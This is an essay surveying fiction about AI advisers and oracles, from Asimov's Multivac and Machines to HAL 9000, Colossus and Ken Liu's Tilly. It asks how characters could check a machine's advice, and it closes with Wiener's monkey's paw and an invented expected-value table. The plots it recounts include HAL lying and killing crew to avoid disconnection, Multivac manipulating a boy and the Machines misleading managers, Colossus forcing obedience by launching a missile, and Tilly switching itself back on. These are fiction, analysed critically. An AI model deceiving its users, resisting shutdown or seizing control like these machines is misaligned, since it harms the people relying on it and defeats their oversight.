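Calvin could have checked Herbie's story by asking Ashe, and Bogert could have asked Lanning, who worked in the same building, but they had gone to the robot to avoid those conversations. People may well ask a machine questions they are too embarrassed to ask a person, and the same embarrassment then keeps them from checking its answer. Calvin and Bogert had some reason to trust Herbie, since he had shown that he could read minds. But like Croesus's test with the tortoise, this showed only that the source knew the facts, not that it would report them plainly.

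In the television series *Mrs. Davis* (2023), created by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, the motive for flattery is commercial. Much of humanity follows an AI that talks to people through earpieces, sets them quests and rewards them with virtual wings. Simone, a nun who wants it switched off, accepts its quest to find the Holy Grail. She tracks down the original programmer and learns that the AI began as an app for a chain of chicken-wing restaurants, with customer satisfaction as its goal. Both the wings and the Grail quest trace back to that app. Herbie cares whether people suffer, but this machine aims to satisfy users, and a nonsensical quest can do that. Simone finds this out from someone who knew what the machine was for, a check that Nayana never made on her family's insurance app.

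### A computer under orders to keep a secret

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spacecraft Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a film by Stanley Kubrick and a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The two men wrote the screenplay and the novel at the same time, according to The Register's *2001* (2018). The versions drifted apart, and they differ most on why HAL goes wrong.

In the film, astronauts David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake on the voyage while three colleagues hibernate. HAL has told a BBC interviewer that he is "foolproof and incapable of error". He also knows the real purpose of the mission, which Bowman and Poole have not been told. Then he reports that the AE-35 unit, which controls the ship's antenna, will fail within seventy-two hours. Bowman retrieves the unit in a small pod, and the astronauts test it and find nothing wrong.

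HAL suggests putting the unit back and waiting for it to fail. This is a good test because he has made a definite prediction with a deadline, so everyone will soon know whether he was right, but it also requires somebody to leave the ship again.

Mission Control reports that, according to a second 9000 computer on Earth, HAL has made a mistake. Two identical machines with the same information should agree, so either one of them is wrong or somebody has given them different information. HAL blames human error, saying that this has always been the cause of such trouble and that the 9000 series has a perfect record. But the record can't show which of two 9000s is wrong, and if every apparent mistake by a 9000 is counted as a human one, it will stay perfect whatever the machines do. HAL would give the same explanation whether or not it was true, so Bowman learns nothing from it.

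Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk. They order HAL to rotate it, and when nothing happens they conclude that he can't hear them. They agree to disconnect him if he proves to be wrong about the unit. HAL reads their lips through the window, so he knows before the test begins what will happen if he fails it. He kills Poole, who is outside replacing the unit, and cuts off life support to the sleeping crew. He refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying the mission is too important to let Bowman jeopardise it. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one at a time. He then learns the purpose of the mission from a recorded message.

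The film never shows why HAL made the false report. It might be an honest mistake that he then kills to cover up, or the first step in a plan. Earlier, he makes a small mistake in describing a chess position, which Poole doesn't notice. This is weak evidence that the false report was an honest mistake too.

The novel is more explicit. LitCharts' *2001*, a study guide to the book, summarises a scene in which Hal, as Clarke spells the name, reports that the replacement unit is also faulty. Bowman asks whether he knows the source of the problem, and Hal says no after an unusually long pause. Bowman then asks whether anything is troubling him. After another long pause, Hal says nothing is wrong and reminds Bowman that Hal is incapable of making an error. Bowman has asked the right question, but the pause is the only hint he gets. The chief programmer on Earth then reports that the fault lies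 in Hal's prediction circuits. When Earth orders the astronauts to disconnect Hal, the antenna fails and the message breaks off.

In the novel, Hal malfunctions because his employers have made him hide the purpose of the voyage from the two people he works with. LitCharts describes a conflict between "truth and the concealment of truth" that wears him down until he makes errors. He might have endured it, but then he is threatened with disconnection, which to him means death. In Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Hal's designer adds that the computer was built to process information without distortion or concealment, so the order to keep a secret contradicted his basic design. With the crew dead, he could stop lying without giving the secret away. The film doesn't give this explanation.

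If the novel is right, HAL has more reason to blame human error than it seems, because people caused the trouble by giving him orders he could not reconcile. But he draws the wrong conclusion, since he was still mistaken about the unit, which was sound.

The astronauts' checks worked fairly well. They inspected the part and got a second opinion from a machine that HAL could not influence. But they had no safe way to act on the result, because HAL, whom they no longer trusted, also controlled the doors and the air. He was both an oracle, which answers questions, and a genie, which carries out actions. If he had only been able to answer questions, he could have kept arguing with Bowman about the antenna, but Poole would have lived.

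Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces a fragment of an earlier draft of the script, from Kubrick's papers, in which a second HAL speaks to Bowman while he is disconnecting the first. It tells him that he is doing the right thing and that HAL has become "dangerously unreliable". The Register calls this second machine benevolent, but Bowman would have had little reason to trust it over the first, except that it agreed with him. The twin in the finished film is a better check because it is far away and comments only on whether the unit will fail.

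In the earliest draft of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer is a roughly humanoid robot named Socrates. As a demonstration for a visitor, its designer tells it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men, and it refuses, citing Asimov's First Law. In the finished film, HAL kills three hibernating men without being ordered to.

### Guidance that serves the machine

Herbie wants to spare people pain, and HAL, in the novel at least, is trying to obey two orders at once. Asimov's Multivac comes to want something nobody assigned it. Multivac is a giant government computer that answers questions in more than a dozen of his stories, published between 1955 and 1983. He modelled the name on UNIVAC, which he wrongly thought meant a machine with one vacuum tube. Its size and duties change from story to story. In "Franchise" (1955), it picks the single citizen it will question to settle an election.

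In Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), the computer Multivac fills Washington, directs the economy and keeps a file on every adult. Every morning it lists the crimes that people are likely to commit, with the probability of each, and officials step in before they happen. Murder has almost disappeared. In return for their privacy, people may take any personal problem to a Multivac station and receive an answer within minutes. An official who runs a station admits that the answers aren't always certain, but he says they are the best available and that what counts is everyone's faith in them.

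One morning the list includes a crime so serious that two officials, Ali Othman and Rafe Leemy, hide it from their chairman. Multivac connects it with Joseph Manners of Baltimore and gives it a probability of 12.3 per cent. The officials put Manners under observation and then under house arrest, and the figure rises to 17.3 per cent. They have him taken into custody, and it reaches 22.4. Manners has no idea what he is supposed to be planning, and a psychic probe finds no sign of a crime.

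His sixteen-year-old son Ben slips out to a Multivac station and asks whether there is any way to help his father. The machine prints a long card telling him to take the expressway to Washington, pose as a courier for a Dr Trumbull, walk deep into the building and pull a small lever when a certain light turns red. Ben can't see what this has to do with his question, but he has complete faith in Multivac and sets off at a run. The guards let him through because he looks exactly like one of Trumbull's pages. Two men seize him before he can pull the lever. Pulling it would have burned out enough of Multivac to require a month of repairs.

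Othman later works out that Multivac arranged the crime and was its intended victim. It needed somebody who looked like the page to come and ask for help, so it gave Ben a reason by accusing his father, Joseph. Multivac files children under their fathers until they turn eighteen, so a warning about Ben looked like a warning about Joseph.

The answer on the card is true in a sense. Ben asked how to help his father, and because he followed the instructions, his father is free by the end of the story and the family is due compensation. The answer is also manipulative, since the machine created the problem it offered to solve. A fact-checker could have approved every line of the card. Ben might have done better to ask what a lever in Washington had to do with his father, or who else would be affected if he pulled it.

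Each step the officials took against Manners raised the probability of the crime when it should have lowered it, which was good evidence that they had the wrong man. They imagined accomplices instead, although Multivac had named none. Othman saw the truth only when an officer telephoned to say that Manners's younger son, Ben, was missing. Once the police were looking for Ben, the probability fell to 19.6 per cent, and around the time of his capture it was below 4 per cent.

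The plot failed because Multivac still had to obey some of its old instructions. It had to report that it was in danger and record the card it gave to Ben. Othman expects it to learn to hide facts and leave things out of its records, after which any instruction it gives might be part of another plot. Everything the officials know about threats comes from Multivac, so they would have no other source to check its reports against. Even the chairman's plan to have it predict disease as well as crime rests on a favourable analysis of its capacity that he ordered from Multivac itself, without thinking to ask whether it wanted the work.

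Othman finally asks Multivac what it wants more than anything else, a question nobody has asked in fifty years. It answers on a small card, "I want to die." Othman had already guessed that it was tired of carrying everyone's troubles, but the card gives no reason, so that remains his theory. His question is an excellent check while the machine is honest about itself, but if Othman is right about what it will learn, the check won't work for long.

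Asimov later wrote that he had borrowed the ending from an old tale about a sibyl, an ancient prophetess. He probably meant a story in Petronius's *Satyricon*, a Roman novel of the first century AD. In it, the Sibyl of Cumae hangs in a jar, and when some boys ask her what she wants, she gives the same answer. So the idea that an oracle might be unhappy in its role dates back to at least ancient Rome.

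### Loyal to the customer

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined an adviser with none of these faults. *The Cyberiad* (1965) is a cycle of comic tales about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot inventors who can build whatever a client can dream of. In one tale, King Mandrillion orders a perfect adviser from Trurl. The machine is wise and entirely devoted to the king. When he asks how to avoid paying for the machine, it helps him cheat Trurl.

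The king gets good advice, and only Trurl is worse off. Trurl had built an adviser that would serve only its owner, and had evidently not considered that its owner might have a dispute with him. No check the king could make would reveal a fault, because for him there isn't one. Leinster's logics help poisoners just as readily, but they would have helped the victims too. Trurl's adviser helps only the king, so anyone who deals with the king has to contend with it.

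Trurl can't hope to outwit a machine that he made to be cleverer than anyone, so he tries to turn the king against it. He sends the adviser letters, and the king has them searched for a code and grows more and more suspicious of a machine that keeps corresponding with its maker. The adviser can't prove its loyalty by declaring it, because a traitor would do the same. The king finally has it taken apart, although it is the only adviser in these stories that never deceived the person who asked for its advice.

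## What happens when people obey the machine, and when they ignore it?

King Mandrillion destroyed a loyal adviser because he stopped trusting it, while Ben Manners nearly wrecked Multivac because he trusted it completely. Researchers call mistakes like Ben's overreliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong or when your own judgement was better. The king made the opposite mistake by rejecting good advice. People who can't tell good advice from bad will make one mistake or the other, and if they merely become warier of machines, they will start rejecting good advice instead of following bad advice.

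An adviser can't punish anyone who ignores it, so writers who want a whole country to obey a machine also need something to turn its advice into a command. Four stories published between 1950 and 1966 each do this differently.

### How advice becomes a command

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the pressure to obey is economic. The story takes place in 2052, when four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the world, plan the global economy. They have ended famine and unemployment, as Deseret News (2026) recounts, and Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require them to protect people. An executive who asks his Machine where to build a plant may ignore the answer, but he will do worse than if he had followed it. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the tropical region, says "We do what it says," though he also calls his Machine a convenience that his people could manage without.

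Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and output drops at a mercury mine in Spain. In the East, waste rises from about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover to nearly a tenth of one per cent. Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, asks a Machine about its mistake over steel, and it replies that the matter admits of no explanation. He tours the regions and finds that members of the Society for Humanity, a movement of powerful men who resent carrying out the Machines' instructions, are connected to almost every failure. He concludes that they are deliberately ignoring correct answers to discredit the Machines, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

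Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist from "Liar!", tells Byerley that nobody can disobey a Machine in this way. When an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine learns how far he strays and in which direction, and adjusts its next answer to compensate. If the right output is 100 tons and a director always makes ten per cent less than he is told to, the Machine will tell him to make about 111. Disobedience therefore can't explain the poor results. Since Calvin and Byerley also agree that the Machines can't be wrong, she infers that the Machines intended the results. She thinks they have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity as a whole and have judged that losing the Machines would harm humanity most, so they are easing their enemies out of important jobs while hurting each of them as little as possible.

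Calvin admits that she is guessing, and it is hard to see what could prove her wrong, because she can count any successful plan as proof that the Machine was right and explain any failed one by saying the Machine meant it to fail. HAL's perfect record was hard to disprove for much the same reason. Calvin does predict that Byerley will constantly run into trouble if he tries to ban the Society, but that would be weak evidence for her theory, since anyone would have trouble banning a club of rich industrialists.

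Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the Mexican canal, lost his position after a cave-in because his figures had not allowed for heavy rain. He protested that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. His superiors took this for an excuse. If Calvin's theory is right, he was probably telling the truth, and the Machine misled him and then let him take the blame. She passes over this unpleasant consequence. Nobody died in the cave-in, but he could not have known that beforehand.

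Byerley finds the idea of a machine-run society horrible. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, since humanity was always at the mercy of forces it didn't understand and the Machines at least understand them. Asimov seems to have been closer to Calvin's view. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he consistently favoured the idea of such a society from this story onwards, and in a 1975 satire he questioned whether a rebellion against one would be desirable.

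In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), set in November 2008, nobody votes because a forecast by the computer Multivac has replaced the election. As Tyler Cowen explains in Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), Multivac already holds most of the relevant economic and political information and can estimate who would win, but it can't measure some social influences. It therefore picks one representative citizen, asks him about the mood of the country, and uses his answers to complete the calculation. This year's citizen, Norman Muller, spends three hours connected to the computer. According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, the only question he remembers afterwards is what he thought of the price of eggs.

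Asimov was extrapolating from the computer UNIVAC, which had forecast the 1952 presidential election from early returns. That forecast was advice in a weak sense, because the voters still decided the election and anyone could compare the prediction with the count. In the story there is no count to check Multivac against. Norman also contributes very little information. A random sample of a thousand voters gives a result accurate to within about three percentage points, but a sample of one gives almost nothing, so the result depends almost entirely on what the computer had already concluded. Norman's main contribution may be to let the country feel that a person was involved. He comes to feel this himself, going in reluctantly and coming out proud of having exercised the nation's franchise.

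The Japanese novelist Kobo Abe explored the problems of forecasting in *Inter Ice Age 4*, which a magazine serialised in 1958 and 1959. Professor Katsumi has built a computer that predicts the future. The authorities forbid him to make political forecasts, so he chooses to predict the life of an ordinary man picked by chance, but someone soon murders the man. A worse difficulty is that people who hear a forecast may change their plans because of it. Abe's characters distinguish a first prediction, of what a person will do if he hears no forecast, from a second, which allows for his having heard the first. A third would have to allow for his having heard the second, and so on.

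In a made-up example, 80 per cent of drivers would take a certain bridge if nobody published a forecast of how many will take it, and each percentage point in a published forecast puts off 0.6 per cent of drivers. If the forecast is *p*, the percentage who take the bridge is 80 − 0.6*p*. A forecast of 80 leads only 32 per cent to take the bridge, and a new forecast of 32 then leads 60.8 per cent to take it. If each new forecast is the last result, the swings get smaller and the forecasts approach 50, the only one that comes true when everybody hears it, since 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50.

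In some situations, more than one forecast would come true if everyone believed it. If everyone believes a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if everyone believes it is sound, it survives. A forecaster whom everyone trusts can't just report the bank's future, because either announcement would be correct. The forecaster has to choose one, and that choice in effect tells depositors whether to withdraw their money.

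In Abe's novel, the computer has predicted that the seas will drown most of the land, and some of Katsumi's colleagues are secretly breeding human beings with gills. The computer also contains a model of Katsumi himself, which telephones him with warnings in his own voice. The model knows the forecast and knows that the living Katsumi will never accept it, so it sides with the people who have decided to kill him. They can tell themselves that they are carrying out his own better-informed wishes. The book ends as Katsumi hears footsteps outside the door.

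In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the machine comes to rule by force. The American government seals a computer inside a mountain and gives it sole control of the country's nuclear missiles, on the theory that it will weigh the facts without panic or anger. To protect it from sabotage, its designers make sure that nobody, including themselves, can get in. Franklin observes that the story reached a wide audience through the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In the film, the computer begins as a useful adviser, reporting that the Soviet Union has a similar system, which American intelligence had missed. It then asks for a link to the other machine. When the two governments become alarmed and cut the link, it launches a missile, and after that everyone has to treat its requests as orders.

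Colossus promises to abolish war, famine and disease, which is roughly what Asimov's Machines have already done. But its designer, Charles Forbin, is appalled, and when Colossus predicts that he will come to love it, he answers "never". He might have objected less under the Machines, which would have moved him to another job. His government made its decisive mistake before Colossus gave any advice, when it removed every means of refusing that advice.

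### A penny a question

In "Nick of Time", a 1960 episode of the television series *The Twilight Zone* written by Richard Matheson, a man obeys a much simpler machine. Don Carter, played by William Shatner, is on his honeymoon when his car breaks down in a small Ohio town. He and his wife, Pat, wait in a diner, where a napkin holder topped with a devil's head answers yes-or-no questions on printed cards for a penny each.

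Don asks whether he will get a promotion, and the card says that it has been decided in his favour. He telephones the office and learns that he has been promoted. From further cards, he comes to believe that he and Pat will be in danger if they leave before three o'clock. They go out a few minutes early, and a car almost runs them over. He soon returns to the table with a handful of pennies and asks the machine where they are going to live.

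The card Don reads as news of his promotion doesn't mention a promotion. Its wording had to suit any question a customer might ask, and Don applies it to his own. He also counts the answers that seem to fit and finds a way to explain those that don't. The near miss in the street is more impressive, but he had spent the previous half hour expecting an accident and was unlikely to be in his usual frame of mind when he crossed the road. He never tries the better test, which would be to ask whether they should stay, then whether they should leave, and see whether the cards agree.

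Delphi's answer to Croesus was vague in the same way, but Croesus was asking about a war, while Don gives up ordinary decisions he could make himself. He carries a rabbit's foot and is unusually willing to believe the machine, so the episode is a poor guide to how other people would behave. Pat tells him that even if the machine can see the future, he should still run his own life. This is a better argument than trying to prove the cards worthless, because it would still hold if another card happened to come true, and it gets him out of the diner. As they drive off, an older and much wearier couple come in, sit down at the same table and ask the machine whether they might leave town today.

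### Machines that know their customers

Don's machine knows nothing about him, but Tilly, the digital assistant in Ken Liu's *The Perfect Match* (Lightspeed, 2012), has watched its user, Sai, for years. Tilly belongs to a company called Centillion. One morning Sai wants coffee, and Tilly recommends a new smoothie place for which it has a coupon. When he repeats that he wants coffee, Tilly tells him to trust it, and he agrees that it always knows best. It has also found him a girlfriend and predicts that he will be in love for at least six months.

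The date goes well and bores him slightly. He and the woman, Ellen, like the same books and laugh at the same jokes, and neither can surprise the other. When the conversation lapses, Tilly suggests Japanese desserts through his earpiece, and he notices a craving for something sweet. He can't tell whether Tilly detected the craving or caused it. Annoyed, he switches the assistant off, which shocks Ellen so much that she goes home early.

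Sai could test Tilly's advice by living without it for a few weeks and seeing what he felt like eating. But when he wakes the next day, Tilly has switched itself back on. It explains that Centillion added a fail-safe because most users would want one. Without time away from Tilly for comparison, Sai can't judge its advice or even show that he has lost anything.

His neighbour Jenny tells him about a harm he could not have discovered from his own case. Some people searching for a home preferred to live among their own race, so Centillion pushed some listings far down their results, though it hid none. Segregation grew, and parts of the city fell into ruin. Each person got roughly what he seemed to want, as Nayana's mother did from the insurance app in Chen's story. The damage fell on the neighbourhoods that the rankings had steered people away from.

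Sai and Jenny try to destroy Tilly by corrupting its data, but the company, Centillion, catches them. Its founder, Christian Rinn, argues with them more than he threatens them. He asks Sai for his mother's telephone number, and Sai can't remember it. Rinn says that people have already moved part of their minds into machines, and that a worse company would replace Centillion. He also says that no search engine can be neutral, because somebody has to decide whether a question about a political candidate leads to the candidate's own site or to a critic's. Then he offers them jobs finding Tilly's faults.

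The point about neutrality is good. The telephone number proves less than Rinn thinks, because people relied on address books long before computers and didn't know every entry by heart. But an address book has no financial interest in whom its owner calls. Liu doesn't share Rinn's fatalism. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, he declines to call any technological trend inevitable and says he is afraid of the people who control the databases, not of the machines. His characters give in anyway, and on the last page, after Sai tells Tilly to turn itself off for the night, a red light keeps blinking in the dark.

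The AI in *Mrs. Davis* (2023), which began as a restaurant chain's app, also rules by pleasing people. It doesn't need a fail-safe, because its users volunteer for more. Simone, a nun, refuses to wear an earpiece, so strangers who use it come up to her and repeat what the AI is telling them to say.

In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012), the state consults a machine called the Sibyl System about its citizens, who have no choice in the matter. The system, which shares its name with a Roman prophetess, scans people's mental states. It tells school leavers which careers suit them and gives everyone a crime coefficient, a number that is supposed to measure how likely they are to break the law. Police officers carry guns that read this number. The trigger locks if the number is below a certain level. Above that level the gun stuns, and at a higher level it kills.

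In the first episode of *Psycho-Pass*, a woman taken hostage by a criminal is so terrified that her own crime coefficient rises to the lethal range, and the police are ready to shoot her. Akane Tsunemori, an inspector on her first day, stuns a colleague to stop him and talks to the woman until the number falls. The scanner may have measured the woman's state of mind correctly, but its reading was a bad guide to what to do about her, because the police took the number as fixed when it depended on how they treated her. Later in the series, a murderer named Makishima keeps a low coefficient even while he kills, and Tsunemori's gun will not fire at him. She eventually learns that the system consists of linked human brains, some of them taken from people like him. She keeps the secret and goes on working for the system because she thinks the country would collapse without it. For the same reason,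 Leinster's technicians could not switch off the tank.

Rehoboam, the computer in the third season of *Westworld* (2020), steers people who don't know that it is advising anyone. A company called Incite uses it to predict how each person's life will go, and employers and other institutions base their decisions on the predictions. Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who can't get a decent job, discovers that it predicts he will kill himself. Nobody would invest in a man with that forecast, and his lack of prospects made it more likely to come true. Abe's forecasts went wrong when people heard about them, but Caleb's was in danger of coming true because he hadn't heard it. When the android Dolores releases the predictions and people read their own, riots break out. Even her opponent Serac, who controls Rehoboam, turns out to have stopped making his own decisions and to be repeating lines it feeds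 him through an earpiece.

### Good advice that nobody takes

In "The Old Man in the Cave", a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone* by Rod Serling, villagers die because they disobey instructions. Ten years after a nuclear war, a small group of survivors depend on a man named Goldsmith, who tells them such things as which food is contaminated. His instructions come from an old man none of them has seen. The villagers have just found a store of tinned food, and the old man has warned them not to touch it.

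Soldiers arrive under a Major French, who tells the villagers that they are fools to starve on the word of a stranger. He opens the food and eats it, and nothing happens to him. Nearly everyone joins in. They force Goldsmith to open the cave, where they discover that the old man is a computer and smash it. By the next day everyone is dead except Goldsmith, who had not eaten.

French had eaten the food himself, but this was weak evidence that it was safe, because radioactive contamination doesn't kill immediately. The townspeople could have let him eat alone and waited a week, but they were hungry and tired of taking orders from somebody they had never met. They ate before they discovered that their adviser was a machine, so a dislike of machines can't have caused their deaths. Goldsmith's secrecy probably did more harm. He had kept them alive for a decade without letting them see why they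 should believe him, so when French, a more persuasive man, arrived, they had only Goldsmith's word to weigh against his.

In Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), distrusting the computer does no visible harm. Earth has defeated the planet Deneb, and the public credits Multivac, the computer that planned the campaign. Three of the men who ran the war meet in private. Henderson, the chief programmer, admits that he made up much of the data because the reports he received were so unreliable. Jablonsky, who interpreted the output, says this hardly mattered, because the computer was short of parts and trained staff, and he had been altering its answers whenever they looked wrong. Lamar Swift, the director, says he guessed that the reports on his desk were worthless, so he tossed a coin whenever he had to make a hard decision.

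All three had good reasons for their distrust, but they kept quiet about it, so each corrected for faults without knowing what the others had already done. The coin was unaffected by these corrections, but it would get ten yes-or-no decisions in a row right only once in 1,024 attempts. Either Swift was extremely lucky or his decisions mattered less than he supposed, and the winners of a war have little reason to ask which. Multivac came out of the war with a splendid reputation, although nobody had followed its advice. Nobody can say whether it would have done better with honest data and proper maintenance.

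Kritzer (2023), in *Better Living Through Algorithms*, imagines people who benefit from obeying an app. Linnea, an office worker, joins Abelique because her boss keeps pressing his staff to try it. The app decides when she gets up, what she eats and what she wears. Because she once wanted to learn to draw, it tells her to draw a dragon before work. She draws a bad one, and another user phones to welcome her to the community of artists. She buys a sketchbook and pencils with the money she saves by taking the bus. Her friend Margo, a journalist, calls the app a cult because people sign up and then do whatever it tells them.

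Margo discovers that a university laboratory built the app around an AI whose goal was to make people happier. The AI started from existing research showing, for instance, that people are happier when they get enough sleep and spend time outdoors, and then tracked how much each piece of advice helped. According to a former graduate student on the project, the AI only tested which of two good things made people happier, and never tried to make anyone unhappy.

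A goal like that could go badly wrong, as Herbie's did. It goes well here partly because the AI checks its advice against how people fare over time, while Herbie considered only the next few minutes. The app also protects its users from people who want to use it for their own ends. When Linnea first lists career goals that she thinks will please Keith, it wipes her answers and asks what she wants for herself. It keeps her usage private, and offers her a report she can forward to Keith to look obedient. It stays out of romance, where Tilly and the insurance app in Mumbai interfered most. It also passes much of its advice through other people. For example, a user who phones to send Linnea home from the office adds, as her own opinion, that the salad the app has planned for dinner is delicious.

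Kritzer also shows the app's drawbacks. Its users are subjects in an experiment without knowing it, and the app has information about their shopping, their movements and the contents of their wardrobes. One woman left her job because the app told her to, although it then paid her bills. Managers turn against it, apparently once they realise that it sends people home on time. After Margo's articles, sellers of diet shakes arrive on the app, and one morning Linnea's wake-up call is a recorded advertisement. She starts ignoring the app, watches reality television and stops drawing. Months later, another artist invites her to the park to paint. Linnea asks whether the app suggested it, and it didn't. While it was under attack, the app had encouraged its users to meet in person, and their friendships continued after they lost interest in its instructions. Forster's characters couldn't have done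 the same, because they had forgotten how to live without the Machine.

### How typical are the warnings?

People who have read widely in the field think that gloomy stories about such machines are common. Franklin calls stories about human overdependence on computers, or replacement by them, commonplace by the 1930s. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also describes revolts against a more or less benign mechanical ruler as commonplace, and lists examples by Francis G. Rayer (1951), Philip K. Dick (1960) and Ira Levin (1970). Morrison writes in *Becoming the Universal Machine* (2004) that Hollywood films had shown computers as monsters for years before taking a kinder view of them in the early 1980s. These informed impressions agree, but none of them is a count. The encyclopedia also lists exceptions, such as John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), in which a kindly machine leaves people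 for their own good because they are stagnating on its generosity.

Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) covers 225 stories and novels about computers and robots from 1930 to 1977, far more than Ascher's survey of 1962. Warrick, a literary scholar, concluded that much of the fiction published after the Second World War was reactionary in its attitude to computers and poorly informed about them. But she chose and interpreted the books as a critic, and her verdict mixes how hostile the stories were with how good she thought they were. It doesn't show how often characters come to harm by taking a computer's advice.

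For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues collected 115 fictional AIs dating from 1912 to 2019, with help from seven specialists (six critics and one writer) from the Japanese science fiction writers' association. Fifty-five of the works came from Japan and 52 from the United States. Experts scored the AIs on features such as friendliness to humans, ability to learn and connection to a network. Two experts' scores agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The researchers then used a statistical procedure to sort the AIs into four groups by similarity.

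| Group | Number of AIs | Average friendliness (0 to 1) | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.84 | The robots of *I, Robot* |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet in *The Terminator* |
| Machine | 18 | 0.58 | The forecasting computer in *Inter Ice Age 4* |

The average score for all 115, weighted by group size, is about 0.73, which hardly suggests that this fiction mainly portrays machines as a menace. The infrastructure group, which is the closest to the machines that run whole societies, scores 0.82 even though it includes Skynet. But a friendly machine can still give terrible advice, as Herbie did when he lied to people he was devoted to, and as Joe did when he only wanted to be useful.

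The sample also limits what the figures can show. Osawa and colleagues asked for influential or unusual works from a spread of periods and media, and took only the most distinctive AI from works that had several. This is a sensible way to map the variety of fictional AIs, but it poorly measures how common each kind is. For example, all of their infrastructure AIs date from 1970 or later, and they suggest that the type mostly arose after computers and telecommunications had developed. But Forster wrote about a Machine running a civilisation over a network in 1909, and Asimov wrote about four Machines running the world economy in 1950.

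They did not score whether characters followed a machine's advice, or what happened to the characters who did. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of stories, say from several decades of magazines, and have readers note who consulted the machine in each story, whether the advice was sound and whether anyone took it. "The Old Man in the Cave" and "The Evitable Conflict" would then count as different results, although an ordinary survey could class both as stories about people who depend on a computer.

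## How did these stories enter scientific argument about question-answering AI?

Scientists borrowed these stories to make a mistake easy to see, as a lawyer uses a hypothetical case, so they didn't need to know how typical the stories were. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), did this in three works between 1950 and 1964. Leinster had already published "A Logic Named Joe", but Wiener drew mostly on folk tales and one Edwardian horror story.

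### A machine for governing

In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener discussed an idea from a review of his earlier work. The reviewer, a Dominican friar named Dubarle, had described a possible *machine à gouverner*, or machine for governing, in *Le Monde* in December 1948. It would gather figures on production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and calculate the most probable course of events. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every contest and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Also in 1950, Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict", in which four Machines plan the world economy.

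Dubarle didn't expect to see his machine soon. He wrote that the rules of human affairs change while people are playing, and gave the example of the Gallup Poll, which picked the wrong winner in the 1948 American election. He thought predictions would stay stable only if a skilled player kept most people ignorant, or if people willingly left their decisions to a few.

Wiener considered the machine far too crude to take control of anybody. He worried that a small group would use it to control everybody else, which is the danger of Trurl's loyal adviser rather than of Colossus. He also doubted that its users would know what to ask for. He thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He knew of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared about the mechanism, not the music. People like that would accept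 a machine's decisions without asking about the principles behind them. Wiener warned that we would never receive "the right answers to our questions unless we ask the right questions". He thought the same was true of armies and corporations, which he regarded as machines with human parts.

### The paw and the broom

Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) in all three works and told it most fully in the last, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The sergeant-major was the second, and he won't talk about what happened to him. He is about to throw the paw on the fire when the father rescues it and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the family's son works brings news that an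 accident has killed him. The company admits no responsibility but offers the parents £200. At the mother's suggestion, they wish for their son back. When they later hear knocking at the door, they use the last wish to send away whatever is there.

"The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Wiener took from Goethe's poem, ends more happily. A sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice to fill a water barrel. The boy is lazy, so he uses the part of a spell he remembers to make a broom fetch the water, which it does promptly and efficiently. When the barrel overflows, he can't remember the words that stop the broom. He is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home, says the words, and scolds him.

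Wiener concluded that magic is "singularly literal-minded", and he expected automatic machines to be the same.

The broom fits this description better than the paw does. As Samuel Arbesman explains in a newsletter on Wiener's use of the tale, the paw's creator meant it to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow, so it may have been looking for a way to hurt the family. A literal paw would have had no reason to deliver the money through a fatal accident rather than a forgotten savings account. Wiener mentions the lesson about fate but draws no conclusion from it. For the tale to apply to machines without malice, they need some other reason to take the terrible route, and one such reason is that it may be the surest way to fulfill the request.

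### What the £200 wish leaves out

In this illustration, which uses invented figures, a machine with no malice has to get the family £200 by Friday. It can cause the factory accident, sell the family's clock, or enter a prize draw. Each has some chance of working, and nothing happens if it fails. The expected gain is that chance multiplied by £200. In the last column, the machine also counts the son's death as a loss of £1 million.

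| Way to get £200 | Chance that it works | Expected gain, money only | Expected gain, son's life counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident and payment | 90% | £180 | −£899,820 |
| Sale of the clock | 70% | £140 | £140 |
| Prize draw | 1% | £2 | £2 |

If the machine ranks the options only by likelihood, it chooses the accident. When the ranking also takes the son's life into account, selling the clock comes first and the accident comes last. The machine is equally capable in both cases, and neither result involves malice toward the son.

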